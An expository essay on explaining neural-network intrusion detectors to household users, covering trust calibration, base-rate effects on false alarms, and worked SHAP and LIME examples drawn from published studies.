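# Explaining neural-network intrusion detectors to non-expert users, and whether explanation earns trust

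## Home intrusion detectors, neural networks and what it means to trust one

An intrusion detection system (or detector) is software that watches network traffic or a device's behaviour and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)*, a survey by Neupane, Ables and colleagues (2022), dates the idea to the early 1980s. Detectors were developed in organisations that employ security analysts to read the alerts. Homes now contain internet-connected cameras, speakers, doorbells and thermostats, often with weak security, and several companies sell detectors to households. The person reading a household alert is usually a non-expert user, who has no training in security or machine learning but must still decide how to respond.

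Many recent detectors use a neural network, a model with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that are set by training on example data. It can detect attacks that nobody has written a rule for, but it outputs only a score, without a reason that a resident could check. Researchers have therefore added explanation methods, extra calculations that estimate which measurements mattered to a prediction, and they often say that explanations will build users' trust.

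That claim treats three questions as one: whether the detector is right about a piece of traffic, whether the explanation accurately describes what the detector computed, and whether the person trusts the detector to the right degree. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. An explanation can accurately describe how the detector produced a false alarm, and a person can be right to trust a detector whose explanations are nonsense.

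### What reaches a home detector

A host-based detector runs on the machine it monitors, while a network-based detector monitors traffic at a point that many machines share. Smart bulbs and doorbells have little computing power to spare, so a home detector is normally network-based. Its natural place is the gateway, the device (usually the Wi-Fi router) that connects the home network to the internet.

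Commercial products sit at different points in the home network. In *Protected or Porous*, Mandalari, Haddadi and colleagues (2023) tested eight of the most popular on the European market. Three were routers, and three were software add-ons for another company's router. One was a box between the internet connection and the router, where it could not see individual devices' hardware addresses. Another plugged into the home network and tricked the devices into sending their traffic through it. All eight report to the resident through a phone app.

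Mandalari and colleagues launched more than 4,000 simulated attacks and privacy threats against 79 devices behind these products. They used only threats that at least three of the products claimed to detect, but found that the products still provided very little protection. No explanation method could have helped, because explanations accompany alerts and most of the failures were missing alerts.

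A detector can run on modest hardware. The research prototype in *MADEA* (2025) runs its monitor on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer comparable to an ordinary home router. The prototype first records the normal traffic of 13 shop-bought devices to build a profile of each.

Encryption hides the content of most traffic that crosses the gateway, but not which machine contacted which address, when, by what protocol, or how much data went each way. Software summarizes the packets of each conversation in a single record called a flow, which includes details such as duration, packet counts and sizes. Neural detectors usually take flows as input.

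### Rules and learned models

A rule-based detector compares traffic with a library of signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks written by security experts. Snort, a widely used free program, works this way. *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes* (Jüttner, Löffler and Buchmann, 2025) gives an example of an alert, "INDICATOR-SCAN ipEye SYN scan". A SYN packet opens a connection, and a SYN scan sends one to port after port (the numbered entry points of a device) to find out which of them answer. ipEye is a scanning tool, so the alert means that someone may be looking for a way into the device.

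A resident could not guess this from the text, and understanding the message would not be enough to act on it. Another Snort message in the same study reports an unreachable port, which may be a sign of probing or just ordinary network traffic. Jüttner and colleagues point out that the reader has to interpret the alert in the context of the particular network, rule out a false alarm and choose a countermeasure, all in their leisure time. Alerts from rule-based detectors are therefore already opaque to households. Unlike with a neural network, though, an expert can open the rule behind such an alert and read the exact condition that the traffic met.

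A learned detector has no explicit rules to inspect. Its makers usually train it either on flows labelled "benign" or "attack", so that it separates the two, or on normal traffic only, so that it flags whatever departs from normal (anomaly detection). Either kind may catch attacks that have no signature. But legitimate behaviour that is unfamiliar also looks suspicious, especially to anomaly detectors, and such behaviour is common in homes. In a student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, *Designing Network Security Tools for Home Users*, Faria, Wang and Lai (2021) note that a company can set policies on what may run on its network while a household has none, and they expect a business detector to raise many false alarms in a home.

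### From a flow to an alert

Suppose a games console exchanges data for an hour with a server it has never contacted. The gateway software records this as one flow: 3,600 seconds, UDP, 200,000 packets and 30 megabytes out, and somewhat more coming back. A neural classifier uses this record to determine whether to raise an alert, as follows.

1. The software converts the flow into a list of numbers, *x*. It rescales the numerical features to a common range, so that byte counts in the millions do not swamp durations in seconds, and it turns a category such as the protocol into a row of zeros with a single one. The list can be long. One public collection of flows that researchers use for training, CICIDS2017, has 78 features per flow.
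2. The first layer of the network computes many weighted sums of these numbers and passes each through a simple non-linear function *f*, which gives *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*). The weights *W* and offsets *b* come from training. Further layers do the same to the output of the layer before.
3. The last layer reduces everything to one number *z*, and a squashing function, 1/(1 + e^−*z*), maps it to an attack score between 0 and 1. If *z* is 2.2, the score is 0.90.
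4. The software compares the score with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8 the resident gets an alert about the console. At 0.95 nothing happens.

During training, the procedure scores flows with known labels and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the score closer to the label. A person chooses the threshold separately. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless flows that the detector flags.

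Every feature of the console's flow went into every weighted sum of the first layer, and the effect of one feature, such as the bytes sent, depends on the values of all the others. Reading the weights would therefore not explain the prediction. Neupane and colleagues likewise criticize detectors of this kind for classifying events as benign or malicious without showing how the inputs led to the output. Post-hoc explanation methods, commonly SHAP and LIME, try to recover that link by giving each feature a score for its part in the prediction. These scores describe the model, but they don't establish whether anyone is stealing data from the console.

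### How households notice and handle trouble now

Most homes don't use any of this. For *Rethinking Home Network Security*, Nthala and Flechais (2018) interviewed 50 home users in the UK, and only two had put a firewall on their router. Others assumed that their internet provider looked after the router or that it was secure out of the box.

Thirty-three people relied on visible harm to notice a problem, which was the most common method. If no money or files had disappeared, they assumed all was well. This misses attacks that harm someone else, such as when a hijacked camera helps flood a stranger's website while still filming normally. Seventeen people relied on intuition. Two of them had seen their screens flash briefly while they were active in political campaigns, and concluded that somebody was spying on them.

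Thirty-eight people had mixed views of security warnings. Some followed them, some did not, and some did either depending on the occasion. One participant always clicked past browser warnings on familiar sites. Another typed an Apple ID and password into a fake pop-up that promised to remove a virus. Yet 11 people spoke well of security alerts, mostly the login notices that Google and Facebook send. One of them, who had never been to Brazil, changed the password after learning of a Gmail login from there.

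Nthala and Flechais suspect that such notices do well because they are rare. Another reason, which seems at least as likely, is that recipients could check the alert against something they knew for certain. A detector's explanation would have to let residents do the same.

Participants turned to other people after an incident. Of the 22 who had suffered one, 20 acted on a recommendation from their software, an online forum or an acquaintance. In the six cases that involved lost money or unknown charges, the victims asked the service provider for a refund. In the other 16, they told family, friends or colleagues. Thirty-six of the 50 participants had given security help to others, and 17 of those had ongoing responsibility for someone else's devices. All of this is self-reported. Because 15 of the 50 worked in security or other technical jobs, the average home is probably less well equipped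 than this sample.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much later work on trust builds on a definition from the study of organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor that party. They treated trustworthiness as a quality of the party being trusted, made up of ability, benevolence and integrity, and distinguished trust from the risk that a person then actually takes. However, their definition covers a party that seems to act of its own will, so it hardly fits a router.

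In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) applied the idea to machines. They defined trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and the agent may be a piece of automation. Reliance is what the person does with the machine. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, because time, effort and workload also affect what people do. A resident may trust the detector and still ignore an alert while cooking, while another may have little trust in it but follow every alert because they have no other plan.

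Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and leads to misuse. They cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day and ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capability and leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. Trust should also be specific. If a detector is good at spotting port scans but poor at spotting data theft, a well-informed user trusts its two kinds of alert differently.

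Lee and See name three kinds of information on which people base trust in automation: performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). A professional analyst learns about a detector's performance every day by following up alerts, but a household rarely finds out which of its alerts were correct. An explanation of a single alert gives process information, which in a home may have to be the main basis for trust.

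*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted only if it results from the system's trustworthiness. Its test is whether a person's trust would rise or fall if the model were made better or worse. Someone who trusts an excellent detector because the app looks professional fails this test. They come to no harm, but they would have trusted a useless detector just as much.

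*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper about lawyers' use of AI, sets out two rates that studies can count: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) name the corresponding errors, calling it over-reliance to accept wrong advice and under-reliance to reject right advice. After reviewing 22 experiments, they warn that trust questionnaires do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by how frequently users follow the machine. A result about "trust" may therefore rest on a questionnaire or on a count of decisions.

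### Why more trust can be the wrong goal

Neupane and colleagues say that explanation in this field aims to build operator trust. A hypothetical household shows why this is difficult. Over a year, its detector raises 40 alerts, of which 4 concern real attacks and 36 are false. Because attacks are rare, even a detector with good test results can produce mostly false alerts. The residents are wary and act on a quarter of the alerts, more or less at random, so they deal with 1 real attack and disrupt their own devices 9 times unnecessarily.

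Now the vendor adds friendly, confident explanations. Residents report more trust, so a questionnaire would make the change look like a success. They act on three quarters of the alerts but still can't tell correct alerts from incorrect ones. As a result, they deal with 3 real attacks and cause 27 needless disruptions. They accept 75% of correct alerts, up from 25%, but catch only 25% of incorrect ones, down from 75%.

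Acting on more false alarms may be worthwhile if it also means catching more attacks, because a missed attack may do far more harm than needlessly unplugging a speaker. But the advice "always act" would catch even more attacks without any explanation, and it would work only until the household grew tired of the alerts and muted the app. Faria and colleagues, who worry about this sort of alert fatigue, also describe a better outcome. Large amounts of data going to an unfamiliar server can mean theft, or can mean that somebody is playing a game online. If an alert names the console and the unusual upload, a resident who spent that hour playing can dismiss it, and can take a similar alert about a doorbell seriously. The resident would then act on more real attacks and fewer false alarms.

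Even this good outcome depends on the second question, whether the explanation is true to the detector. If the console's score came from something in the flow other than the upload, the resident dismissed the alert for a reason unrelated to why it appeared.

### Whom an explanation serves

Different readers use explanations for different purposes. Model developers use them for debugging, to find out why the network classified an attack as normal traffic or relied on an accidental pattern in the training data. They can look at thousands of explanations at once and do not need them to be polished, only faithful. A security analyst works through a queue of alerts, deciding for each whether to escalate it, block something or keep the evidence for later. A feature score helps the analyst if it points to where to look next, because the analyst can check it against logs and with colleagues.

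A resident has to decide whether to unplug the doorbell tonight. They have no logs, and a list of feature names with decimal scores doesn't help them decide. But they know things that neither professional knows, such as who was at home, which gadget is new and who was playing a game. Neupane and colleagues do not include residents among the stakeholders that explainable detectors should serve, listing only developers, defence practitioners and investors.

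The relative or friend whom the resident would probably call is also an audience for the explanation. Many of Nthala and Flechais's participants took their problems to such a person, so a technical explanation that is useless to the doorbell's owner may still be worth sending if it is easy to pass on.

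## Why a neural detector is hard for a household to trust

A household has three reasons to hesitate to trust a neural detector. Nobody can see directly from the network why it raised an alert, the resident usually cannot find out whether the alert was correct, and most alerts may be false because attacks are rare. Explanation methods address the first problem. They help residents check alerts only under certain conditions, and they do not change how rare attacks are.

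All three problems appear in a detector designed for homes. In *Explainable and Optimally Configured Artificial Neural Networks for Attack Detection*, Sohail, Fan and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to recognise attacks on smart-home devices. They added explanations because they believe normal users find such a complex model hard to trust. They also published enough numbers for readers to work out how much trust the detector deserves.

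### A smart-home detector with 99.9% accuracy

The training data come from IoTID20, a public collection of 625,783 flows from a smart-home network. About 94% of the flows are attacks. Most of the attacks come from Mirai, a malicious program that hijacks cameras and similar devices and uses them to flood other machines with traffic. The rest are scans, SYN floods (masses of requests to open a connection) and attacks in which an intruder impersonates another device on the local network.

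Sohail and colleagues trained three versions of the detector. One separates attacks from normal traffic, one sorts flows into five classes, and one sorts them into nine. They searched 1,000 combinations of settings for each version and chose a small network with a single hidden layer of 200 neurons. They report accuracies of 99.9%, 99.7% and 97.7%, respectively.

They also report recall, the share of a class's flows that the detector labels correctly. Averaging recall across classes, weighted by class size, gives the share of all flows labeled correctly. On the 156,354 test flows, that share is lower than the headline accuracy, and much lower for nine classes. The last column below shows what a program would score if it gave every flow the most common class's label.

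| Version | Reported accuracy | Flows labelled correctly | Always answering the commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or normal | 99.9% | 99.1% | 93.7% |
| Five classes | 99.7% | 94.7% | 66.6% |
| Nine classes | 97.7% | 73.2% | 29.2% |

Part of the gap may come from how the paper defines accuracy. For each class, its formula calculates the share of flows the detector correctly placed inside or outside that class, then averages those shares. If the nine-class version mistakes one kind of flood for another, the flow counts as an error for those two classes and as a success for the other seven. This does not explain the whole gap, because applying the formula to the published recall gives 94.0% for nine classes and 99.1% for two, both below the headline figures.

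The detector's errors are very uneven across attack types. The nine-class version correctly labels 99.8% of SYN floods but only about 5% (roughly 720 of 14,001) of Mirai's HTTP floods, which bombard a website with page requests. It still labels nearly all the others as some kind of attack, because it passes only about 350 attack flows of any kind as normal. A resident would therefore get an alert naming the wrong attack. The remedy is probably the same for two kinds of flood from the same hijacked camera, but any explanation attached to the alert would give reasons for the wrong label.

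### Reasons that nobody can read

About 70 features per flow remained after some of the data's columns were discarded, so the first layer alone has around 14,000 weights. Even this small network is therefore opaque.

It is less clear whether this opacity is what makes people distrust a detector. Pevný and Dědič (2020), in *Nested Multiple Instance Learning in Modelling of HTTP network traffic*, expect it to hold back neural detectors because people tend not to trust systems they do not understand. Sohail and colleagues assume much the same, but they do not test this by showing explanations to users. Nthala and Flechais's participants praised login notices, though presumably few recipients knew how Google or Facebook picks out a suspicious login, which suggests that people can trust a detector without understanding it.

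Opacity probably harms trust more before the household has any experience with the detector. An expert can judge a Snort rule before it has ever fired, but people have to judge a neural network by its track record, which a household is poorly equipped to keep.

### Errors that a resident cannot check

Suppose a detector flags a camera. If the alert is false and the resident unplugs the camera, nothing bad happens, so the detector seems to have prevented an attack. If the alert is true and the resident ignores it, the attack may harm only strangers, so the alert seems to have been false. Because residents can draw the wrong conclusion in both cases, trust based on such experience is unlikely to match the detector's actual reliability.

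A resident could judge an alert better if it mentioned something they can verify, but that depends on which input features the detector uses. Sohail and colleagues removed the source and destination addresses, the destination port and the protocol before training because they considered them unimportant. Removing addresses makes sense, since a network that sees them may simply memorise the attacker's address in the test laboratory. But a faithful explanation of this detector could then never mention which server the camera contacted, which is one of the few facts a resident might recognise. The app could print the address next to the alert, but only as background information, because the detector did not use it.

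Pevný and Dědič built a network that looks for infected computers using the web addresses each computer requests. To explain an alert, their method removes the requests to one server at a time, each time choosing the server whose removal lowers the network's score most, and then lists the removed servers. Explanations take the form "This computer was found infected because it has communicated with these servers". They designed these explanations for security analysts, but a resident could at least spot a familiar name in the list.

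An alert also has to identify the device, because a household with two dozen gadgets cannot do much with an alert about an unknown one. Of the eight commercial products that Mandalari and colleagues tested, only three correctly identified any of the connected devices. The others left the labelling to the user.

Households also have little outside help. *Cybersecurity Guidance for Smart Homes* (2026) collected 46 distinct recommendations from 21 official sources in eleven countries. Most concern passwords, updates and switching off unneeded features, and only two sources recommend checking which devices are connected. *When Googling it doesn't work* (2021) adds that product designs vary so much that users cannot be sure instructions will work on their model.

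### Why most alerts may be false

The attack-or-normal version of the detector catches 99.9% of attacks. It also flags 1,276 of the 9,851 normal flows in the test data, a false positive rate of 13%. Yet 99.1% of its alerts are correct, because the test data contain 146,503 attacks and far fewer normal flows. In a home, most flows are normal and few are attacks.

A short calculation gives the effect of the mixture. Let *N* be the number of flows, *b* the base rate (the share of flows that are attacks), *t* the share of attacks the detector catches, and *f* the false positive rate.

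- There are *Nb* attacks, of which the detector flags *Nbt*. These are the true alerts.
- There are *N*(1 − *b*) harmless flows, of which it flags *N*(1 − *b*)*f*. These are the false alerts.
- The share of alerts that are true is therefore *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The number of flows cancels out.

With the test data's base rate of 0.937, the formula gives the 99.1% above. If only one flow in 10,000 were an attack, an illustrative figure, the share of the same detector's alerts that are true would fall to 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.13), or about one in 1,300. With a false positive rate of 0.1% instead of 13%, it would be about one in 11.

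One attack in 10,000 flows is not an especially harsh assumption, since a home with 50,000 flows a day would then have five attack flows every day. The detector would catch all five but also raise about 6,500 false alerts, or 50 at the lower false positive rate. When attacks are rare and the detector catches nearly all of them, the number of false alerts per true alert is roughly *f* / *b*, so for half of the alerts to be true, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate.

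Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in 1999, and De Carli and Mignano, in *Network Security for Home IoT Devices Must Involve the User*, applied it to Kitsune, a leading anomaly detector whose makers tested it on nine attacks. De Carli and Mignano assumed that each attack happens once a day and lasts ten minutes, and that the detector makes one decision a minute, so 10 of the day's 1,440 decisions concern an attack. Between 0.4% and 65% of the alerts would then be true, depending on the attack, with a median of 43%. They call these assumptions an oversimplification. Attacks are probably rarer than one a day, which would lower the share of true alerts.

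Nobody knows the right base rate for a home, and the share of true alerts depends heavily on it. Pevný and Dědič's test traffic gives one indication, though it came from computers rather than household gadgets. About 0.4% of its five-minute windows of activity came from infected machines, many of which had intrusive advertising software. The table below shows the share of alerts that would be true at that base rate and at two others, for a detector that catches 99.9% of attacks.

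| Share of traffic that is attacks | False positive rate 13% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% (test data of Sohail and colleagues) | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4% (test data of Pevný and Dědič) | 3% | 79% | 97% |
| 0.01% (illustrative) | 0.08% | 9% | 50% |

A false positive rate of 0.1% might be good or useless, depending on how often homes come under attack. Vendors' statistics do not settle how often that happens. NETGEAR's *The Smart Home Is the New Frontline* reports an average of 29 attack attempts a day per home, based on 6.1 million homes that use its security service. But NETGEAR sells protection against such attempts, and it counts only what its own service recognised, which leaves out attacks the service missed and may include harmless traffic.

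The formula also needs a realistic false positive rate, and the 13% comes from a laboratory dataset. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) warns against applying benchmark rates to real deployments. The rate in a home could be lower, especially if the vendor raises the alert threshold. Sohail and colleagues attribute the weaker results on normal flows to there being few of them in the training data, which the vendor could also correct. The rate could also be higher, since real homes contain devices and habits that the dataset lacks.

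### Detectors and products on home traffic

More recent tests have used traffic from real households. *ConCap* (2025), which presents a tool for generating labelled attack traffic, describes an experiment on a home network with about 50 devices in regular use, such as games consoles, phones and smart-home gadgets. The researchers recorded about 20 gigabytes of traffic and made sure it contained no attacks. They then used one laptop to guess passwords on another. They trained five models, including a deep neural network, on most of the recording and tested them on the rest. Every model flagged fewer than one harmless flow in 1,000, and the neural network caught all the password-guessing flows.

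This is far better than 13%, but the models had seen this household's normal traffic and the same attack during training. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested models trained on two standard benchmark datasets against three exploits published in 2024. The detection rate stayed below 60% for all three and mostly below 25%. The researchers present both experiments as demonstrations of their tool, but the second is closer to the situation of a vendor who ships the same model to every customer.

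False alarm rates also vary by device. *MADEA* used recordings of healthy devices from an earlier project and reported two false positive rates for each. The higher rate was 0% for a Magic Home device, 0.18% for a smart bulb and 9.29% for a Google Home Mini speaker. A bulb does only a few things, while a speaker's traffic probably depends on what people ask it. A household with both would have reason to trust the detector on the bulb and doubt it on the speaker, but would need to know these figures.

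A percentage also means little unless the reader knows what the detector counts. *NOS-Gate* (2026) simulates a home gateway that checks 64 flows four times a second. It makes 3.69 million decisions in four simulated hours, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means about 3,700 false alarms. An app could merge most of them into a few notifications, but the way it merged them would then matter as much to the resident as the detector's accuracy.

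Commercial products, by contrast, raise few false alarms but miss most threats. When Mandalari and colleagues left 12 devices connected to each of the eight products for a month, the products raised only one false alert in total, when one of them mistook harmless traffic from the test gateway for a scan. But on average they detected only 3 of 14 security threats, and three products detected none. Five claimed to detect unusual behaviour, but none of those five noticed when a speaker began to behave like a different speaker. The researchers suspect that vendors choose cautious settings to avoid false alarms and service outages.

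That would be a sensible response to the base-rate problem, but the detector would miss more attacks. The resident would no longer face a stream of doubtful alerts, and might instead take a quiet app as proof that the home is safe, which is overtrust in Lee and See's sense.

In a later test of four routers, at least the best one did better. According to Bitdefender's *Securing the Smart Home* (2024), the testing organisation AV-Comparatives found that the best router detected 61–80% of new malicious websites and the other three 31–60%. Scores for resisting attacks ranged from 0 to 8.7 out of 10. The best router runs Bitdefender's software, and Bitdefender commissioned the test, according to AV-Comparatives' *Single Product Tests and Reviews*. Bitdefender's summary gives no false alarm rates, so a buyer cannot tell how many false alarms came with the extra detections.

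### Should the resident decide at all?

If residents cannot check alerts, a vendor might prefer to let the detector block suspicious traffic without asking them. In *Closing the Loop*, Korkmaz, Bicakci and Uzunay (2026) built such a system for company and industrial networks. When the detector raises an alert, the system disconnects the device in about a third of a second and cancels the digital certificate the device needs to rejoin the network, both without confirmation. The detector caught all 24 simulated attacks on the one device they tested.

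De Carli and Mignano argue that a home detector cannot be left to decide on its own what to block, mainly because they consider its share of false alerts too high. They also hold that people should keep control of their own devices, and that unexplained malfunctions, such as a television that drops off the network after a false alarm, would worsen people's already troubled relationship with security. Finally, some repairs, such as a factory reset or a firmware update, need a person to do them. Edwards, Poole and Stoll had already questioned the trend of taking security decisions away from users in *Security Automation Considered Harmful?*, though they granted that automation could have benefits.

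In *Security Design*, an essay on Schneier on Security, the security writer Bruce Schneier blames systems that demand counterintuitive behaviour, rather than the people who fail to comply. He was writing about security in general, but in a home his argument supports automatic blocking, which spares residents a judgement they lack the training and information to make.

Involving the resident helps if they have information that the detector lacks. The share of false alerts is a weaker argument for involving them than it first appears. It implies that an automatic blocker will often be wrong, but a resident might be wrong just as often, and one who cannot tell true alerts from false ones only adds delay.

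De Carli and Mignano's two example scenarios differ in whether the resident has knowledge that no detector could supply. In one, a living-room camera sends unusual bursts of data. The resident confirms that nobody in the house is operating it, sees it turning by itself, suspects an abusive former partner and disables it. In the other, a smart fridge running old, vulnerable software begins to flood other machines with traffic. Here the resident only has to follow instructions to reset and update the fridge, and the system could have cut it off from the internet first and explained afterwards.

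The harm done by a wrong block matters too. A fridge can do without the internet for an evening, but wrongly blocking a door lock or heating system is more serious. Undoing the block also has to be easy. In the system of Korkmaz and colleagues, the exclusion lasts until someone issues a new certificate, which a company's administrator can do but a household probably can't. *Informing the Design of Privacy-Empowering Tools for the Connected Home* (2020), which reports on a home firewall called Aretha, also found that blocking could break devices and apps in ways that users did not notice immediately.

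The study proposed a compromise, suggested by one of its participants, in which experts would draw up lists of destinations to block, and users could switch the lists on and override them when something stopped working. Existing tools already divide the work in different ways. *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things* (2021) describes one that blocks intruders itself, one that isolates a suspicious device and notifies the user, and Aretha, which trains users to manage a firewall. Isolating the device and notifying the user seems the most promising approach for a home, provided that the isolation is temporary and the resident can lift it.

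Residents may not want many questions. De Carli and Mignano led ten students through simulated incidents and asked how likely they would be to use such a system at home. The answers averaged 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. One student said it would depend on the system's accuracy, and another would rather give up the internet than receive frequent alerts. The researchers say that ten students are too few to support general conclusions.

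Residents would still need explanations if the response were automated, but for a different purpose. Someone whose television has just lost its connection wants to know what happened, whether it was a mistake and how to undo it. They can often judge the disconnection better than an abstract warning because they can see its effect.

### What an explanation could repair

An explanation can describe in readable terms why the network raised an alert, if it is faithful. For Sohail and colleagues' detector, SHAP ranks flow duration as the most influential feature overall. That may help a developer, but a resident can't compare flow duration with anything they know. All 1,276 false alerts in the test would have come with the same kind of reasons.

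Explanations in terms the resident can check would do more, and the base-rate formula shows how much. Suppose that one alert in 11 is true, and that good explanations let the resident dismiss nine out of ten false alerts and no true ones. Half of the remaining alerts would then be true, up from one in 11. But if only one alert in 1,300 is true, dismissing the same share of false alerts still leaves about 130 of them for each real attack. No household would read 1,300 explanations to find one attack, so such a detector needs a lower false positive rate before anyone works on its explanations.

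An alert could also show how often alerts of its kind turn out to be true. Lee and See list such performance information as a basis for trust, and a resident can use it without understanding the model. The vendor cannot take this figure from a benchmark because it depends on how common attacks are in real homes. Instead, the vendor would have to follow up a sample of alerts with the households that received them.

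## How explanations of a detector's alerts are produced

The method that produces an explanation partly determines whether it mentions anything a resident can verify. Most methods are post-hoc, meaning a separate calculation examines the detector after training. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025) divides these methods into two groups. Black-box methods, such as SHAP and LIME, only feed inputs to the detector and observe its scores. White-box methods, such as Integrated Gradients, also use the network's weights, so in practice only the vendor could apply them to a commercial product. A few researchers instead build detectors that produce reasons as part of each prediction.

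To compare the methods, suppose that a detector uses only two features of a flow, its duration and its number of SYN packets (requests to open a connection). It gives a flow from a smart doorbell an attack score of 0.90, and the app raises an alert because the threshold is 0.80.

### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It takes the difference between the flagged flow's score and the detector's average score on some reference traffic, and divides that difference among the features. To do this, it uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players.

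1. The developer chooses the reference flows.
2. For each subset *S* of the features, the software computes *v*(*S*), the detector's average score when the features in *S* keep the flagged flow's values and the rest take values from the reference flows. A feature outside *S* counts as unknown.
3. The software adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the score rises when feature *i* becomes known. The average of these rises is the attribution of feature *i*.

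For *n* features in a set *N*, the formula is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The table applies the formula to the doorbell's flow with two sets of reference traffic.

| Features known | Score, first reference traffic | Score, second reference traffic |
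|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Duration only | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| SYN count only | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Attribution of duration** | **0.45** | **0.10** |
| **Attribution of SYN count** | **0.35** | **0.10** |

With the first reference traffic, learning the duration first raises the score by 0.30, from 0.10 to 0.40. Learning it after the SYN count raises the score by 0.60, from 0.30 to 0.90. The duration's attribution is the average of the two, 0.45. The SYN count adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.35. The attributions sum to 0.80, the difference between 0.90 and 0.10.

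The two features raise the score by a total of 0.50 when their separate effects are added, but by 0.80 together. SHAP splits the extra 0.30 equally between them. This is a reasonable convention, but the network contains no such split.

With the second reference traffic, both attributions fall to 0.10, although the flow and the detector are the same. This might happen if the developer replaced ordinary household traffic with data made up largely of attacks, such as the smart-home data that Sohail and colleagues used. Both results are correct, but they compare the flow with different traffic. A resident wants to know why the flow looks suspicious compared with normal traffic, and might wrongly conclude from the two 0.10 attributions that the evidence for the alert is weak.

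Real detectors have too many features for the full calculation. The one in Mane and Rao (2021), *Explaining Network Intrusion Detection System Using Explainable AI Framework*, takes 122 inputs, which form about 5 × 10<sup>36</sup> subsets. The common SHAP software tries only a sample of the subsets. It uses the one trained detector throughout and fills in the unknown features from reference flows, whereas Mane and Rao describe SHAP as training a separate model for each subset. Filling in features can create impossible flows, such as one that lasts a second but carries an hour's worth of video, and the detector's scores for these flows still count towards the explanation.

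To use a SHAP explanation, a non-expert would need to know what traffic the flow is being compared with and whether each feature raised or lowered the detector's score. They would also need to know that a value of 0.45 for duration is a share of that score, not the probability that the duration is abnormal.

### The plots for a smart-home detector

Sohail and colleagues present their SHAP results in three kinds of plot. The first is the overall ranking of features by the size of their attributions across many flows, with Flow_Duration at the top. The second shows whether high or low values of each feature raise the score. The third, a force plot, explains a single flow by showing how much each feature raises or lowers the score from a baseline. In their example, TotLen_Fwd_pkts (the total length of packets sent in the flow's forward direction) raises the score and ACK_Flag_Cnt lowers it.

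A resident could do little with these plots. The ranking does not show whether this flow was too long or too short, or how long such flows normally last. ACK_Flag_Cnt is the number of packets that acknowledge data. Almost every packet in an ordinary TCP connection does so, so neither a high nor a low count is alarming in itself. Even a resident who looked up the name would not know what to check in the house.

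The force plot may also be misleading. Sohail and colleagues describe its baseline of 0.07 as the average predicted probability of an attack. But 94% of the flows in the test data were attacks and the detector recognised over 99% of them, so that average should be well above 0.9. The baseline is much closer to the 6% of flows that were normal, so unless the researchers used mostly normal flows as the reference, the plot probably shows the probability that the flow is normal. In that case the packet length made the flow look less like an attack, and a resident would conclude the opposite from the plot.

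Mane and Rao's SHAP plot is similarly puzzling because a high value of "dst_host_serror_rate" lowers the predicted chance of an attack. This feature is the share of recent connections to a machine that failed while opening, which usually rises during a SYN flood. Yet with another method, Mane and Rao changed a record's classification from normal to attack partly by raising the same feature. Their network has separate outputs for normal traffic and attacks, so this plot may also show the output for normal traffic.

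Another limitation of Sohail and colleagues' plots is that they explain models trained on a subset of 10,000 records, not the detector trained on the full data. The attack-or-normal model trained on the subset flagged 29 of 150 harmless test flows, or 19%, compared with 13% for the full detector. The two networks may rely on different features. If a vendor did the same, the app would explain its alerts to residents using a model that didn't produce them.

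### LIME: a simple formula around one flow

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It fits a simple formula that imitates the detector only for flows similar to the flagged one.

1. The software makes many altered copies of the flow by changing some of its features.
2. The detector scores every copy.
3. The software gives more weight to copies that resemble the original.
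4. It fits a weighted sum, *g*(*z*) = *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*z*<sub>n</sub>, to the scores. Each *z*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the copy keeps the original's value (or range of values) for feature *i*, and 0 otherwise. The largest weights form the explanation.

LIME minimises Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*), where *f* is the detector, π(*z*) weights each sample *z* by closeness, and Ω penalises the use of many features.

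The four flows scored with the first reference traffic can serve as the doorbell's altered copies. Suppose the closeness weight is 1 for the original flow and halves with each changed feature. Without the penalty, the best fit then gives duration a weight of 0.50 and the SYN count a weight of 0.40. If all four copies count equally, the weights are 0.45 and 0.35, the same as SHAP's. The explanation therefore depends on a setting the reader never sees. With the unequal closeness weights, the formula also fits imperfectly, giving the doorbell's flow 0.87 instead of 0.90 and a flow with both features changed −0.03, a score the detector cannot produce.

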